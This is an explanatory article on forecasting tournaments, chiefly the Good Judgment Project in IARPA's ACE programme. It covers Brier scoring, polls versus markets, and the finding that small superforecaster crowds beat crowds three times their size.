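# Small Elite Forecaster Teams versus Large Crowds in Forecasting Tournaments

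## How forecasting tournaments work and how forecasts are scored

In a forecasting tournament, people, teams or algorithms assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. All entrants are given the same questions and scored by the same rule, so the organisers can compare how accurate their forecasts were. A tournament can test, for example, whether a small group of people with the best records predicts world events better than a much larger, less selected crowd.

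Forecasting tournaments built on a study of political experts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists and found that they had trouble outperforming even simple statistical models. The study had no public winners or losers because Tetlock had to promise the experts anonymity to get them to take part. Its design also gave them no incentive to do their best.

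### The ACE tournament

Much of the later evidence comes from the Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) programme, which ran from 2011 to 2015. Its sponsor was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Intelligence agencies must often rely on human judgement to forecast events for which there are too few data to build a statistical model. IARPA's call for proposals, *Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE) Program* (2010), asked for ways to collect judgements from more than a thousand scattered analysts and combine them into one forecast. The benchmark was the simple average of forecasts from a separate group of people recruited by the government's test team. Competitors had to improve on that average by 20% in the first year, 35% in the second and 50% in the third. These targets were demanding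 because, on IARPA's reading of earlier research, simple averages and ordinary prediction markets had proved hard to beat in many fields.

Five research groups competed. Contractors led some of them, so papers from the winning team are only roughly right to describe all five as university-based. Draper, an engineering laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, headed one team. *US Intelligence Agencies Want to Crowdsource the Future (Sign Up Here!)* (Ross, 2011) reported that another, from Applied Research Associates, was about to open a website to the public. SciStarter, a site for volunteer science projects, carried an appeal from Jacobs Technology in Ann Arbor. Under the rules, each group recruited its own volunteers, who could not take part in the rival studies. IARPA sent every group the same questions and let each group decide how to elicit and combine the answers.

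The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from the University of Pennsylvania, won the tournament. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the project's best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% on 86.2% of all daily forecasts. It also reports that the project beat the simple average of a control group of untrained people working alone by 60%, and the other teams by 40%. These are the winners' own figures, though IARPA chose the questions and the official measure of accuracy. IARPA (2017) also announced the public release of millions of the project's forecasts, so outsiders can check the data.

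The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. They needed at least a bachelor's degree and had to take about two hours of psychological and political knowledge tests before starting. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) report in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* that 83% of participants were men, 76% were US citizens, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. Their average age was 36. Even the "ordinary" crowd in this tournament was therefore a rather selected group. The first season began with 2,246 people, whom the researchers randomly assigned to different working conditions, so the project's tournament entry was also a set of experiments.

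Regardless of accuracy, a volunteer who answered at least 25 questions received $150 for the first season and $250 for each later one, plus $100 for returning. IARPA had ruled out paying for performance, so accurate forecasters were rewarded with a place on a public leaderboard.

### What the questions looked like

A tournament question needs a deadline and an outcome that nobody can dispute afterwards. ACE questions included whether Silvio Berlusconi would resign or otherwise lose office as Italy's leader before 1 January 2012, and "Who will be inaugurated as President of Russia in 2012?" *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) mentions two more, on whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by the end of September 2011 and whether the price of Brent crude oil futures would pass $115 by a given date. Most questions had two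 possible answers. Some had three to five, and some were conditional, asking what would follow if something else happened first.

The four seasons lasted about nine months each and produced 85, 114, 147 and 136 questions with known outcomes. Half of the questions stayed open for 82 days or more, and forecasters could revise their answers as often as they liked until a question closed.

### Polls and markets

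There are two common ways to get one probability from many people. One is a prediction poll, in which people state probabilities and are scored on their accuracy, and a formula combines their answers into a single number called the aggregate. The simplest formula is the average, so if one person says 40% and another says 10%, the aggregate is 25%. More complex formulas give some people more weight than others or push the result away from 50%, which is called extremizing.

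In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. *Crowd prediction systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a contract that pays $1 if the Republican candidate wins a US presidential election. If the contract trades at $0.30, the market's estimate of the chance of a Republican win is roughly 30%. The price is already the aggregate forecast, so no separate formula is necessary.

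The Good Judgment Project ran both. Its markets used play money: each trader started with $10,000 of it, contracts paid $100 or nothing, and the last price before midnight Pacific Time counted as that day's forecast. In the earlier version traders bought from and sold to one another, which works poorly when few of them show up. A later version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, put an automated market maker on the other side of every trade. It set the price of a "yes" contract by the formula

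price = 100 × e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b)),

where y and n are the quantities of "yes" and "no" contracts that traders have bought and b controls how sharply the price reacts. The project fixed b at 250. In a new market, where both contracts cost $50, a purchase of 100 "yes" contracts moves the price to $59.87. A lone trader with new information can therefore always act on it.

### The Brier score

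ACE measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a forecast and what happened. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. In the original version one adds up the squared distances for every possible answer. Take a forecast of 80% for an event that then happens. The forecaster has given 0.8 to "yes", which turned out to be 1, and 0.2 to "no", which turned out to be 0:

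(0.8 − 1)² + (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

Lower scores are better, and the scale runs from 0 to 2. Many later studies keep only the first of the two terms, so the same forecast scores 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Forecast | Event happens: 0–2 scale | Event happens: 0–1 scale | It does not happen: 0–2 scale | It does not happen: 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
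| 80% | 0.08 | 0.04 | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Squaring the errors penalizes confident errors heavily. It also gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they actually believe. If a person believes that an event has probability q but reports p, their expected score on the 0–2 scale is 2q(1 − p)² + 2(1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper.

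A forecaster whose percentages are exactly right still scores above zero. Someone who says 80% and is right 80% of the time will average 0.32, because each correct forecast scores 0.08 and each wrong one scores 1.28. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, puts 0.32 around the middle of the field in ACE. Being 93% sure and right 93% of the time gives about 0.13, close to the scores of the best individuals.

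A score on a single question is weak evidence of skill. On 1 September 2011 ACE asked forecasters whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would occur in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the usual rate for a four-month period, and sensibly lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death, so the answer was yes. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on the question, about what a constant forecast of 15% would have earned, while untrained people working alone did slightly better at 1.31. Over a whole season, the trained teams were more accurate.

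The two scales are easy to confuse when comparing studies. A score of 0.16 is excellent on the ACE scale but mediocre on the other, where it is equivalent to an ACE score of 0.32. Even the project's leaders have mixed them up. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) write out the two-term formula for a 60% forecast but give the possible results as 0.16 and 0.36, when the terms add up to 0.32 and 0.72.

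Scores from different sets of questions are not comparable either, even on the same scale. Some sets are easier, and scores also depend on the number of possible answers. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly scores 0.50 on a two-way question and 0.67 on a three-way one. Where the answers have a natural order, such as price ranges, ACE used a variant of the rule that penalizes near misses less. For one crowd in the last season, Atanasov and colleagues calculated a score of 0.156 under this variant and 0.18 under the plain rule, on the same questions. Readers can safely use the percentage difference between two groups only if both answered the same questions under the same rule. In this literature, "20% better" normally means a Brier score 20% lower.

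The main alternative to the Brier score is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its best value is 0, and it falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. It penalizes misplaced certainty more heavily than the Brier score does, so researchers often use it to check that a result does not depend on the choice of scoring rule.

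### Calibration and discrimination

Two forecasters can reach the same Brier score in different ways, so researchers split the score into parts. One part, calibration, is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster says 70% on ten occasions and seven of the events occur, she is well calibrated at that level.

Calibration alone is not worth much. Suppose that five out of ten events will happen, and that a forecaster says 50% to all ten. Her calibration is perfect, her forecasts are useless, and her score is 0.50. A second forecaster says 80% to five of the events, four of which happen, and 20% to the other five, one of which happens. He is equally well calibrated and scores 0.32. The difference is discrimination (some papers say "resolution"), which measures how well forecasts separate the events that happen from those that do not. The pieces fit together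 as

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

For the second forecaster this is 0 − 0.18 + 0.50. The last term depends only on how often the events occur, not on the forecaster's skill. Mellers and colleagues illustrate this with rain, which is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson because Philadelphia's weather varies more.

Volunteers in the Good Judgment Project were generally well calibrated, but least so when they were completely certain. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for those made in the final fifth. Mellers and colleagues attributed this to people who made up their minds early and did not return to update their forecasts.

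### Daily scores and missing forecasts

Questions stayed open for months, and in ACE all of a person's forecasts counted toward their score. The Good Judgment Project gave each forecaster in its polls a Brier score for every day a question was open, using their most recent forecast on days without a new one. It averaged these daily scores over the question's life, and then averaged the results across questions.

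For example, a question might stay open for 100 days and end in "yes". One forecaster says 60% on the first day and never updates, so she scores 0.32 every day and overall. A second also starts at 60% but moves to 90% on day 51. He scores 0.32 for fifty days and 0.02 for fifty, an average of 0.17. A third makes her first forecast, 90%, on day 51. For the days she missed, the project imputed (filled in) the average score of the active forecasters in her condition, or experimental group. If that average was 0.30, her overall score is 0.16. Forecasters who skipped a question entirely received their group's average for every day it was open.

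Imputation removes the temptation to answer only easy questions, because anyone who skips a hard question receives the group's poor score on it. Skipping questions therefore hurts strong forecasters and helps weak ones. The carry-over rule affects everyone, since an outdated forecast keeps worsening a forecaster's score until it is replaced. Most people updated little, averaging 1.5 forecasts per question in the first season. In their 2019 chapter, Mellers and colleagues name frequency of updating as the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy. Part of that link is presumably built into the scoring. A season's score in ACE measures attention as well as judgement, so a forecaster with good judgement who seldom logged in would have looked mediocre.

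### Two expectations about crowds

Before the tournament, there were good reasons to expect either the small elite teams or the large crowd to win. One school of thought emphasises a group's size and diversity. Individual judgements contain noise, and if one person is ten points too high and another ten points too low, their average is exactly right. Adding more people cancels more of the noise, provided that they do not all err in the same direction. Diversity helps because people with different information and habits of thought are less likely to make the same errors. James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* popularised this argument. On this view, dismissing 98% of the forecasters throws away information and risks leaving a small set of people who think alike.

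The other school holds that crowds are accurate when their members are. If forecasting skill is real and lasts from year to year, a manager should find the best forecasters and listen only to them. Some earlier studies of polls supported this view, finding that small groups chosen for past accuracy tended to beat larger ones.

Tetlock and colleagues informally asked experts what to expect if the Good Judgment Project grouped its top forecasters together, and got contradictory answers. Some thought these forecasters had been lucky and would soon fall back towards the average, or that being named superforecasters would go to their heads. Others said that past performance and intelligence best predict future performance, and that able people improve in each other's company. The project acted on the second view, and after each season it named the top 2% of its forecasters superforecasters and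 put them in teams of their own.

Atanasov and colleagues expected a small elite crowd to do better in a poll, but they were less sure about a market, where a shortage of traders might cancel out the gain in skill. The fourth season of ACE was the first with enough superforecasters to fill both a poll and a market, and the elite crowd did better in both.

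## The test of elite groups against crowds three times their size

Early comparisons of superforecasters with prediction markets usually varied both the forecasters and the system they used. Kokotajlo quotes a claim that teams of superforecasters beat prediction markets by 15% to 30%, but the traders in those markets were ordinary volunteers. The gap could have come from better forecasters, a better system, or both. Separating these effects requires testing both kinds of forecasters in both kinds of system, which Atanasov and colleagues did with data from the fourth season of ACE. They published the results in the *International Journal of Forecasting*, online in 2024 and in a 2025 issue.

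### Four crowds and 136 questions

By the fourth season, the Good Judgment Project had 261 superforecasters. It put 139 in a prediction poll, the Superpoll, and 122 in a prediction market, the Supermarket. Superpoll members belonged to ten teams of 12 to 16 people. They could discuss the questions with their teammates, but they each gave their own forecast and did not have to agree with their team. Supermarket traders worked alone.

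Everyone else belonged to the sub-elite crowds, which consisted of volunteers who had not reached the top 2% and newcomers who had no record yet. The project ran a team poll with 430 of them and a market with 404, so each sub-elite crowd was more than three times as large as the elite crowd in the same system. (One breakdown in the paper swaps the two figures, which hardly changes the ratios.)

All four crowds forecast the same 136 questions. At the same time each day, the researchers recorded the market prices and the polls' combined forecasts, and scored both by the same rule. They combined the poll forecasts with a formula that gives more weight to recent forecasts and to accurate, active forecasters, then extremizes the result. They fitted the formula's settings to data from the first three seasons, so results from the fourth did not influence them.

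### Keeping a small market alive

The Supermarket was the riskier half of the design, because a trader in a small market may find nobody to trade with. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) describes an extreme case in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows that they know nothing about it. Nobody will bet against the informed person, so the price never reflects what she knows.

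Hanson's remedy was the automated market maker that the project later adopted, the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). In effect, traders take over a forecast from one another. A trader who changes the price earns the logarithmic score of her new probability minus the score of the probability she replaced. She makes money if she moved the forecast in the right direction and loses money if she did not. In the project's markets, where contracts paid $100, this comes to

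profit = 100 × b × ln(new probability / old probability),

where both probabilities are those of the outcome that occurs and b is the same setting as in the price formula, 250.

In the earlier example, a trader buys 100 "yes" contracts and moves a new market from $50.00 to $59.87. The price rises as she buys, so she pays about $55 per contract on average, or $5,500 in total. If the event happens, the contracts pay $10,000 and she makes about $4,500, which is what the formula gives for a move from 50% to 59.87%. If it does not happen, she loses the $5,500, which is what the formula gives for the fall in the probability of "no" from 50% to 40.13%.

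Hanson shows that the sponsor, who covers the traders' winnings, pays only for the difference between the opening and final forecasts, however many people trade in between. On a yes-or-no question that opened at 50%, the project could lose at most 100 × 250 × ln 2, or about $17,300 of play money.

A high value of b also means that each trade moves the price less. A trader who spent her entire opening balance of $10,000 on one new question would have moved its price only from $50 to about $66.

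The project tested the automated market maker in the third season, before relying on one for the Supermarket. It randomly assigned 664 people to an order-book market, where they could trade only with one another, and 679 to an LMSR market, which used the automated market maker. It balanced new and returning volunteers between the two, and midway through the season it added people to bring each group to 750. The two markets were about equally active, with a median of 80 traders per question in the order-book market and 74 in the LMSR market, and roughly 300 orders per question in each. Over 147 questions, the LMSR market scored 0.211 and the order-book market 0.245 (lower is better), a 14% improvement (p = 0.024).

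Atanasov and colleagues found that the two markets were about equally accurate on busy questions, and that the order-book market fell furthest behind on questions with fewer than 100 traders. It was also less accurate early in a question's life, but had nearly caught up by the time the question closed. These results fit Hanson's theory, but they are only suggestive. Traders chose which questions to trade on, so questions with few traders may have differed in other ways. The correlation between the number of traders and the accuracy gap was also weak, at 0.17.

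A recent example from a real-money market supports the same conclusion. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compares prices on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on events, with poll-based forecasts of the 2024 US elections. Kalshi was more accurate than every poll-based forecaster in the national race, the battleground states and the Senate races. It did worse than FiveThirtyEight, a statistical forecasting site, only in the House districts, where there was little trading.

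The third-season test also helps explain why two papers from the same project seem to disagree about markets. In *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, published in 2017, Atanasov and other members of the project randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to markets or polls and collected forecasts on 261 events. Team polls beat order-book markets once the researchers combined the poll forecasts with a suitable formula. In the fourth season, the polls no longer had a clear lead when compared with LMSR markets.

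### The people mattered more than the system

The four crowds scored as follows. Lower is better for the Brier score and the calibration error, and higher is better for the logarithmic score and discrimination.

| Crowd | People | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superpoll | 139 | 0.156 | −0.270 | 0.009 | 0.44 |
| Supermarket | 122 | 0.173 | −0.300 | 0.021 | 0.43 |
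| Sub-elite team poll | 430 | 0.203 | −0.328 | 0.008 | 0.37 |
| Sub-elite market | 404 | 0.215 | −0.350 | 0.011 | 0.38 |

The elite crowd's Brier score was 23% lower than the larger crowd's in the polls and 20% lower in the markets. Across both systems, the difference was 0.045, or about 21%. Its standard error was 0.010, so the 95% range is roughly 0.025 to 0.065. Logarithmic scores showed similar elite advantages of 18% and 14%.

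The choice between a poll and a market mattered much less. Polls scored 0.015 lower than markets, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = .13). The elite advantage was about the same size in both systems, so the feared shortage of traders in a small market did not occur.

Most of the gain behind the older claim about superforecasters and markets came from using superforecasters rather than from replacing a market with a poll. The score falls from 0.215 in the ordinary market to 0.156 in the Superpoll, a 27% improvement. Replacing the ordinary traders with superforecasters first lowers the score by 0.042, and then switching to a poll lowers it by another 0.017. If the switch to a poll comes first, it accounts for only 0.012 and the superforecasters for 0.047. The Supermarket even beat the ordinary team poll, although its traders had no teammates and no formula was used to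 improve its prices, so teamwork among superforecasters cannot explain the whole elite advantage.

The elite groups had a large average advantage, but scores varied much more from question to question. Each crowd's scores had a standard deviation of 0.24 to 0.33, about six times the elite advantage, so the larger crowd could easily come out ahead on any single question. The researchers could still detect the difference because every crowd answered the same questions, which let them account for each question's difficulty. An organisation that compared two groups on a dozen questions would probably learn very little about which was better.

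The difference between polls and markets was 0.015 with a standard error of 0.010, which is compatible with anything from a tiny advantage for markets to a lead of about 0.035 for polls. The data rule out a large advantage for markets, but the tie does not show that the two systems are equally good.

### Why the elite forecasts were better

Elite forecasters might have done better because their percentages were more honest, or because they knew more about which events would happen. The breakdown of the scores favours knowledge. In the polls, the calibration errors of the elite and sub-elite crowds were almost identical, at 0.009 and 0.008. The difference was in discrimination, where the elite crowd scored 0.44 and the larger one 0.37. This accounts for the whole gap between their plain Brier scores of 0.18 and 0.25. (These are higher than the scores in the table because the plain rule gives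 no credit for near misses.)

A 70% forecast was about equally reliable from either crowd, but the elite crowd could more often give forecasts near 0% or 100% without becoming overconfident. Recalibration cannot produce this skill. If a crowd gives 60% both to events that will happen and to events that will not, a formula that turns every 60% into 75% still gives them all the same forecast.

*Partial Information Framework* (2015) offers a possible explanation by estimating how much information each person's forecasts contain. It applies a statistical model to the forecasts of 100 ACE participants, of whom 31 were superforecasters, 33 were members of ordinary teams and 36 worked alone. By this measure, the superforecasters generally had more information than the people who worked alone. Some of it may have come from their teammates, since superforecasters could share what they found with other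 very active people. The model cannot be used to determine whether they were better at finding information or just received more of it from others.

In the markets, too, the elite crowd had better discrimination, 0.43 against 0.38, but poor calibration offset some of the gain. The Supermarket's calibration error of 0.021 was the worst of the four. Its prices stayed too close to 50%, and a modest extremizing formula would have lowered its score from 0.173 to 0.161. Sluggish price setting may be part of the cause, and Atanasov and colleagues mention a lower b as another possible remedy. Other kinds of market also have this problem. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that political prices on Kalshi and on Polymarket, another betting platform, are often too close to 50%.

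### What else differed between the crowds

The project did not assign superforecasters to the two systems at random. The 107 who had spent the third season in the Superpoll could choose, and 85 stayed. Newly promoted superforecasters mostly joined the kind of system they knew. For example, all 82 who came from markets joined the Supermarket, and 45 of the 47 who came from ordinary team polls joined the Superpoll. As a result, Superpoll veterans made up 61% of the Superpoll in the fourth season but 18% of the Supermarket.

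The Superpoll's larger share of returning superforecasters could have helped it, because they tended to be better than new ones. In the third season, when all superforecasters worked in the Superpoll, the returning ones had individual Brier scores 0.02 to 0.025 lower than the new ones. If that edge carried over fully to the combined forecast, the larger share would explain half or more of the Superpoll's 0.017 lead over the Supermarket. This estimate is crude, because better individual scores need not improve the combined forecast's score by the same amount.

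According to the paper, self-selection may have given the Superpoll a small benefit but is unlikely to have changed the overall result. The Superpoll's lead was not significant, and the Supermarket would have needed a swing equivalent to 25% of the Brier score to be significantly better. This makes it unlikely that self-selection hid a large advantage for markets, but it does not settle whether polls have a small one. The sub-elite crowds provide better evidence on that question because the project assigned them at random. Their poll beat their market by 6%, which is also well within what chance could produce.

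A more serious problem affects the main result, the elite crowd's 21% advantage. Researchers cannot assign good track records at random, and the elite and sub-elite crowds differed in much more than skill. About 62% of the sub-elite forecasters had joined the project that season, whereas almost all the superforecasters had just competed in the previous one. The project had also invited superforecasters to in-person workshops and paid for their travel. Superforecasters were unusually active too, answering on average more than 70% of the questions and making more than five forecasts on each, which ACE's daily scoring rewards.

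The 21% therefore measures the combined effect of several factors, including talent, practice, status, workshops and effort. For an organisation that can reproduce them all, it hardly matters which of them produced the gain. An organisation that picks people with good records but gives them little time or reason to update their forecasts should expect a smaller gain.

The sub-elite crowds were also weaker than a normal crowd, because after each season the project took the top 2% of forecasters out of the ordinary groups and generally did not put them back. The experiment thus compared the best forecasters with a crowd that lacked most of its proven talent. It does not show how much a manager would gain by dropping the ordinary members from a full crowd that includes the elite.

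The difference could be large in a market, where a few good traders can correct everyone else's mistakes. Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and 98,906 events from 2023 to 2025. The Jerusalem Post reports that they found about 3% of traders were responsible for most of the price discovery, the process by which new information enters the price. The researchers add in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that these accounts consistently profit, which suggests that they are not just lucky. Their working paper suggests that an open market may already get much of the benefit of an elite without anyone selecting one. The fourth season of ACE had no market that mixed superforecasters with everyone else, so it offers no direct test of that possibility.

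The kind of question also matters. The ACE questions covered geopolitics, economics and public health. They had clear answers, and three quarters closed within about five months. Superforecasters had earned their status on questions of this kind. Atanasov and colleagues recommend that future work test elite crowds on long-term trends and rare events. Forecasters may wait years for feedback on such questions, so it takes far longer to find out who is good.

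## Choosing people by track record

After each season of 85 to 147 questions, the Good Judgment Project ranked people within their condition, such as working alone, working in a team or trading in a market. It ranked them by Brier score in the polls and by final earnings in the markets. It invited the top 2% of each condition to become superforecasters and scored them again on new questions the following season.

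The project ranked people within their own condition and promoted the top 2%, which would be eight people in a condition of 400. This kept the comparison fair. Trained teams were more accurate than untrained people working alone, so a single ranking would have favoured people assigned to the better conditions. Random assignment gave each condition a similar mix of talent, so the best 2% of one were probably about as able as the best 2% of another.

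Superforecasters kept their status even after a bad season, unless they dropped out or asked to rejoin the ordinary crowd. The elite group could therefore include people who had qualified through luck.

Atanasov and colleagues explain that the project chose the 2% cutoff to suit the tournament and did not mean it to be universal. Studies with fewer participants may need a lower bar. The data don't show how well a top 5% would have done, because superforecasters worked together under different conditions from everyone else. *Book Review* (2016), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, objects to treating superforecasters as a separate kind of person. It points out that every group has a top 2% and reports no evidence of a gap between these forecasters and the rest. In a condition of 400 people, the ninth-best forecaster would have missed the cutoff but was probably about as good as the eighth.

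### Regression to the mean

A season's ranking reflects both skill and luck. The people at the very top usually had a lot of both, but only skill carries over to the next season, so their results should fall back towards the average. This effect, called regression to the mean, is larger when the correlation between one season's results and the next is lower. Last season's ranking predicts the next one perfectly if the correlation is 1 and is useless if it is 0.

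Atanasov and colleagues measured this correlation for ordinary forecasters who stayed in the same kind of system for two seasons in a row. It was 0.38 for 549 people in polls and 0.20 for 591 in markets. Skill therefore persists, but many people's ranks changed a lot. A likely reason the correlation was lower in markets is that one large bet can make or ruin a trader's season, whereas a single question can add at most 2 points to the total used to calculate a forecaster's average Brier score.

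To see what a correlation of 0.38 means for an elite, suppose that results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and that an organiser picks the top 2%. The cutoff is 2.05 standard deviations above the mean. The average lead of the people above it equals the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the share of people selected:

0.0484 / 0.02 = 2.42 standard deviations.

Their expected lead in the next season is this number multiplied by the correlation:

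0.38 × 2.42 = 0.92 standard deviations.

A forecaster with a lead of 0.92 is still better than about 82% of the field. But the group has lost more than 60% of its original lead, and only about 11% of its members should finish in the top 2% again. With the markets' correlation of 0.20, the expected lead falls to 0.48.

A longer record improves predictions of later performance only modestly. If every pair of seasons correlated at 0.38, the average of two seasons would correlate with a third at about 0.46. Forecasters in the top 2% on that two-season average could expect to score about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in the third season.

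### Why the superforecasters kept their lead

The actual superforecasters did much better than this calculation suggests. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone, Murray and colleagues, 2015) followed the people whom the project promoted to elite teams each year. Two years in a row, the expected fall towards the mean did not happen, and the superforecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions on a wide range of topics. According to *Superforecasters*, a summary by the Association for Psychological Science, the teams of the first year's best performers significantly outperformed all the other groups.

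AI Impacts, a research group, reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Kokotajlo takes this to mean that they stayed in the top 2%, and concludes that their success was not mostly luck. The figure is hard to interpret because superforecasters who stayed in the project normally kept their status regardless of their scores. If 70% did finish in the top 2% again, and only skill and luck affected results, then results would have to correlate at about 0.95 between seasons, which is well above any published figure.

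The calculation may be too pessimistic, partly because the correlation of 0.38 excludes forecasters who won promotion, switched systems or dropped out. Kokotajlo gives a correlation of 0.65 across all forecasters. With that correlation, the top 2% would have an expected lead of 1.57, and about 27% of them would repeat their success. But removing the top 2% from a bell curve only lowers a correlation of 0.65 to about 0.63, so most of the gap between 0.65 and 0.38 must have other causes, such as different samples or measures of performance.

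The other reason is that the teammates, workshops and status that came with promotion may have improved people's forecasts enough to hide the regression to the mean. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* finds support for four explanations of superforecasters' success, which reinforce one another: mental abilities and styles of thinking, skills specific to forecasting, motivation and commitment, and better working environments. It concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created".

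Several of these explanations have separate evidence. People who do well on reasoning tests tend to forecast better, though the link is modest. In a later tournament, volunteers who chose to complete a training module were more accurate than those who skipped it, and the researchers argued that this was mostly an effect of the training. Motivation also matters. In *Are "superforecasters" a real phenomenon?*, an online discussion, a commenter who seems to have competed describes the best performers as people who checked the news often and updated their forecasts. Sometimes they updated after an event had happened but a few days before the question closed, which improved their scores under the daily scoring rule without requiring any foresight.

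The same commenter describes a check that almost anyone can learn. After estimating the chance that an event will happen in the next four months, a forecaster asks what she would have said for one month. If the two estimates are about the same, she has probably ignored the deadline and needs to revise one of them.

The project invited everyone who qualified, so no equally good group stayed in ordinary conditions. If it had promoted a random half of the top 2%, the later gap in accuracy between the two halves would have shown how much promotion itself contributed.

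### Promotion from markets and from polls

Because market rankings were less reliable, Atanasov and colleagues expected superforecasters who had qualified in a market to do worse than those who had qualified in a poll. They could check this in the third season because all the superforecasters then worked in the same poll. The newly promoted superforecasters included 21 people from markets, 26 from team polls and 25 who had worked alone in polls.

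The three groups did about equally well. Those who had worked alone averaged a Brier score of 0.196. The team-poll recruits scored 0.003 lower and the market recruits 0.005 lower, but neither difference was significant. The groups were small, so the market recruits' true average could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.02 better to 0.01 worse than that of people who had worked alone.

It is unclear why a less reliable ranking produced equally good recruits. The correlation of 0.20 describes traders who did not reach the top 2%, and those who did may have been more consistent. Working in elite teams may also have evened out differences between the recruits. An organisation with a working prediction market can recruit from its top traders. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that a poll may be the better choice for a new project that wants to identify good forecasters as well as produce good forecasts.

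### How far a record carries over

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, studied 515 members of the project who forecast alone. They randomly split each person's questions into two halves and found a correlation of 0.74 between accuracy on one half and accuracy on the other. They put the correlation between one season and the next at only about 0.45, even though a season usually had more questions than one of these halves. A shortage of questions therefore cannot fully explain why rankings change between seasons. People may also change, for example by spending less time on the tournament.

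Track records are less predictive when the kind of question changes. In Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, the correlation between performance inside and outside an expert's specialty was 0.39 for calibration and 0.31 for discrimination. The correlations between short-range and long-range forecasts were somewhat higher, at 0.53 for calibration and 0.44 for discrimination. A good record in one area is some evidence of skill in another, but an organiser should prefer people who earned their records on similar questions.

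Forecasters can also be ranked by how much they improve the group's forecast. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom make the same forecast while one makes a very different one. The twentieth may know something that the others do not, but gets no credit for it in a ranking by individual accuracy. The contribution score instead compares the accuracy of the combined forecast with and without each person, so people who improve it can rank above others with slightly better individual scores.

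### Finding good forecasters without a record

Because a record takes so long to build, researchers have looked for other signs of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein collected 89 correlations between such signs and forecasting accuracy from 16 papers. The median correlation strength was 0.20 for measures that do not require knowing any outcomes. These papers used different questions and participants, so Atanasov and Himmelstein then tested several measures on the same 515 forecasters. They calculated each behavioural measure on one half of a person's questions and compared it with accuracy on the other half.

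The table gives the strength of each link, ignoring its sign. The last column is that strength multiplied by 2.42, which is the lead an organiser could expect from picking the top 2% on that measure if the bell-curve calculation applies.

| Sign of skill | Correlation with accuracy on other questions | Expected lead of the top 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Past accuracy | 0.74 | 1.79 |
| Agreement with peers, all forecasts | 0.60 | 1.45 |
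| Agreement with peers, first forecasts only | 0.52 | 1.26 |
| Updating in small steps | 0.45 | 1.09 |
| Updating often | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Political knowledge tests | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 | 0 |

These leads apply to other questions from the same period. They would probably shrink by the next season, as the lead from past accuracy does.

Agreement with peers was the best substitute for a record. To calculate it, the organiser replaces the unknown outcome in the Brier score with the crowd's combined forecast. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

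2 × (person's forecast − crowd's forecast)².

An agreement score measures how far a person's forecast is from the crowd's, and a lower score means closer agreement. If the crowd says 70%, a person who says 60% scores 0.02 and a person who says 20% scores 0.50. People who stay close to the combined forecast tend to be accurate because it is usually more accurate than most individuals. An organiser can use the score as soon as several people have answered. In an earlier test with 30 questions, the person with the better agreement score was more accurate on new questions in about 65% of pairs.

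If most of the crowd makes the same mistake, scoring people by their agreement with the crowd gives good scores to those who share the mistake and bad scores to those who correctly disagree. An organiser who announces the rule in advance also encourages people to copy the crowd. Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest that agreement may be most useful for finding a small group whose combined forecast matches that of a larger crowd. It is less suited to finding accurate people with unusual views.

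Updating habits are harder to explain as simple conformity. Accurate forecasters tended to revise their forecasts often and by small amounts, and each person's updating frequency was extremely stable across questions (0.98). Answering more questions, by contrast, was associated with lower accuracy in this sample.

Atanasov and Himmelstein also combined the measures in a statistical model that drops those that add little. When the model had no accuracy data, the strongest predictor of skill was how closely a person's first forecasts agreed with those of their peers. Frequent updating and first forecasts further from 50% also predicted greater skill, while reasoning tests added only a little. When accuracy data for half the questions were available, agreement with peers still improved the predictions, but the tests did not.

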